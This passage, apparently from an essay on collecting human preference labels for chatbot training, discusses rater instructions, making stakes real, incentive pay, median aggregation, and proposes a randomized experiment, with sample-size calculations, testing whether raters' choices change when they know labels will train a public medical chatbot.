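The easiest step is to record what raters were told. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) publishes the exact instructions for Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by 3,603 people in five countries. Raters were told to follow their own opinions and not an outside rubric, so anyone who uses the data later can see that the labels were not meant to extend the designers' judgment. A full record would also cover how raters were paid, how their work was checked, what the company said about the use of the labels, and whether raters believed it. Without such records, nobody can tell whether two batches of labels differ because of the question, the stakes or the raters, though the records don't correct any labels.

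Telling raters how the data will be used is almost as easy, but it can change the labels in ways the company doesn't intend. It makes most sense when raters have authority, or when the designers also had real users in mind. As with jurors, a message that mentions only one kind of mistake would bias the verdicts, so it should mention both. Li and colleagues found that people already rated prompts about direct dangers, such as self-harm, as more harmful than prompts about psychological or social harm. A single sentence may also have little effect, as it did in the study that compared factual labels with verdicts about rules.

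A company could make the stakes real by carrying out a random sample of raters' choices, as economists do when they pay for one round of a game. Suppose one comparison in 50 comes from a consenting user who is waiting for an answer, and the company sends that user the reply the rater picks. A rater who labels 50 pairs then has a 64% chance of choosing at least one reply that a user receives. The rater is solely responsible for that choice, which matters because the dictator games suggest that people feel less responsible when they share a decision. A small chance of real consequences may be enough, since people with a one-in-ten chance of being paid made much the same choices about delayed payment as people who were certain to be paid.

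This option is slow and raises privacy problems, and someone must first check that both replies are medically sound. It also tests what would help one particular person, which may not be the best general policy. It is therefore better suited to a company that wants evidence about users' needs than to one that wants raters to set a policy.

Paying for accuracy works best for facts. For preferences, *How Humans Help LLMs* explains that a company can't base a rater's pay on how well the finished chatbot performs, because the results arrive late and depend on many raters' labels. Repeated items can at least show who is answering at random. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. But 20 repeats give only a rough measure.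 A rater who agrees with herself 80% of the time could easily match on anywhere from 12 to 19 of them, so the company shouldn't base pay on small differences.

Taking the median of raters' answers removes the reward for exaggerating on a scale, as in the example of three raters who set a level of caution, but it doesn't help if stakes move most raters in the same direction. When there are only two replies, the median is the majority's choice. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a guarantee for their more elaborate method, but only for reward functions that are a weighted sum of a reply's features. They leave other kinds to future work, and companies usually use large neural networks as reward models. The median also ignores how strongly people feel. Whether that is fair is a moral question, and Coyne argues that companies must answer it before choosing how to combine the votes of raters with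 authority.

### The missing experiment

Researchers still need to test whether preference raters choose differently when they know that their labels will train a chatbot for the public. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) is a good model for such a study, although the researchers varied the layout of the task and not its stakes. They randomly assigned 917 people to one of five versions of a task that asked whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets, and every version covered the same 3,000. The share of labels that marked a tweet as offensive ranged from 51.6%, when both questions appeared on one screen, to 59.0%, when people judged all their tweets for offensive language before judging any for hate speech. The researchers then trained separate models on each version's labels.

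To test whether stakes affect labels, a study could randomly assign raters to two groups. The first group would read that its labels will help train a chatbot that patients use. The second would read that researchers will study its labels, which won't affect any chatbot the public uses. Both statements must be true, so a company would have to release a model trained on the first group's labels and use any model trained on the second group's labels only for research. Pay, checks, time limits and message length should be the same for both groups.

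The pairs should include some where most raters favour the cautious reply and others where most favour the direct one. Some pairs should appear twice. In the invented figures below, raters with nothing at stake judge carefully half the time and otherwise pick at random. When they judge carefully, they always give the same answer to a pair.

| Effect of knowing the stakes | First pair: choose the cautious reply | Second pair: choose the cautious reply | Same answer when a pair is repeated |
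|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 63% |
| Raters are always careful | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Raters favour caution more | 70% | 50% | 63% |

Extra care strengthens whichever majority already exists, so the second pair can distinguish it from extra caution, which the first pair alone can't do. The repeated pairs provide another check and test the claim that many raters have no opinion. If raters in the training group take longer over each pair but still contradict themselves as often, inattention is probably not the main reason.

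Extra caution could still mean either that raters are more concerned about patients or that they are trying to steer the chatbot. A third group could help to separate these explanations. As in the experiment proposed for moral judgments, this group's choices would go straight to individual patients and would not be used for training. Only concern for patients should make raters in this group more cautious.

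To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470 independent labels per group

Labels from one rater are not independent, because some people favour caution on almost every pair. If each rater gives 50 labels and any two labels from the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, the researchers need 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times as many labels as they would if the labels were independent. That is about 5,100 labels per group, from roughly 100 raters. If the correlation is 0.10, they need about 170 raters per group. A company that already employs thousands of raters could easily afford either number.

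With 100 raters per group, finding no difference would rule out an average shift of more than about 3.5 points in either direction. Averages can hide opposite changes, as Fitzgerald argues, so the researchers should also decide in advance which kinds of pairs to compare. If each rater judged 25 pairs about medicines and 25 about cooking, about 110 raters per group would be enough to detect a shift 5 points larger for medicines, provided that a rater who leans towards caution does so equally on both subjects. Changes on single pairs are much harder to detect. If 100 raters per group each judged 50 of 100 pairs, every pair would get about 50 labels per group, enough to detect only changes of about 27 points or more.

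The researchers should then train several models on each group's labels and compare the models' answers to new questions. Accuracy scores could fail to show the effect. Kern and colleagues found that models did no better on test labels from their own version of the task than on labels from the others, even though the versions had produced different labels. They trained each model ten times from different random starting points, which helps separate the effect of the labels from chance variation in training.

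If the models differ, the researchers will still need an outside standard to decide which set of labels is better. If the labels are meant to extend the designers' judgment, the researchers could compare them with verdicts the designers reached after careful discussion. For medical facts, they could ask pharmacists who don't know which group produced which labels. If the company wants raters to have authority, it should give a representative panel time to discuss the consequences and then ask how cautious the chatbot ought to be.
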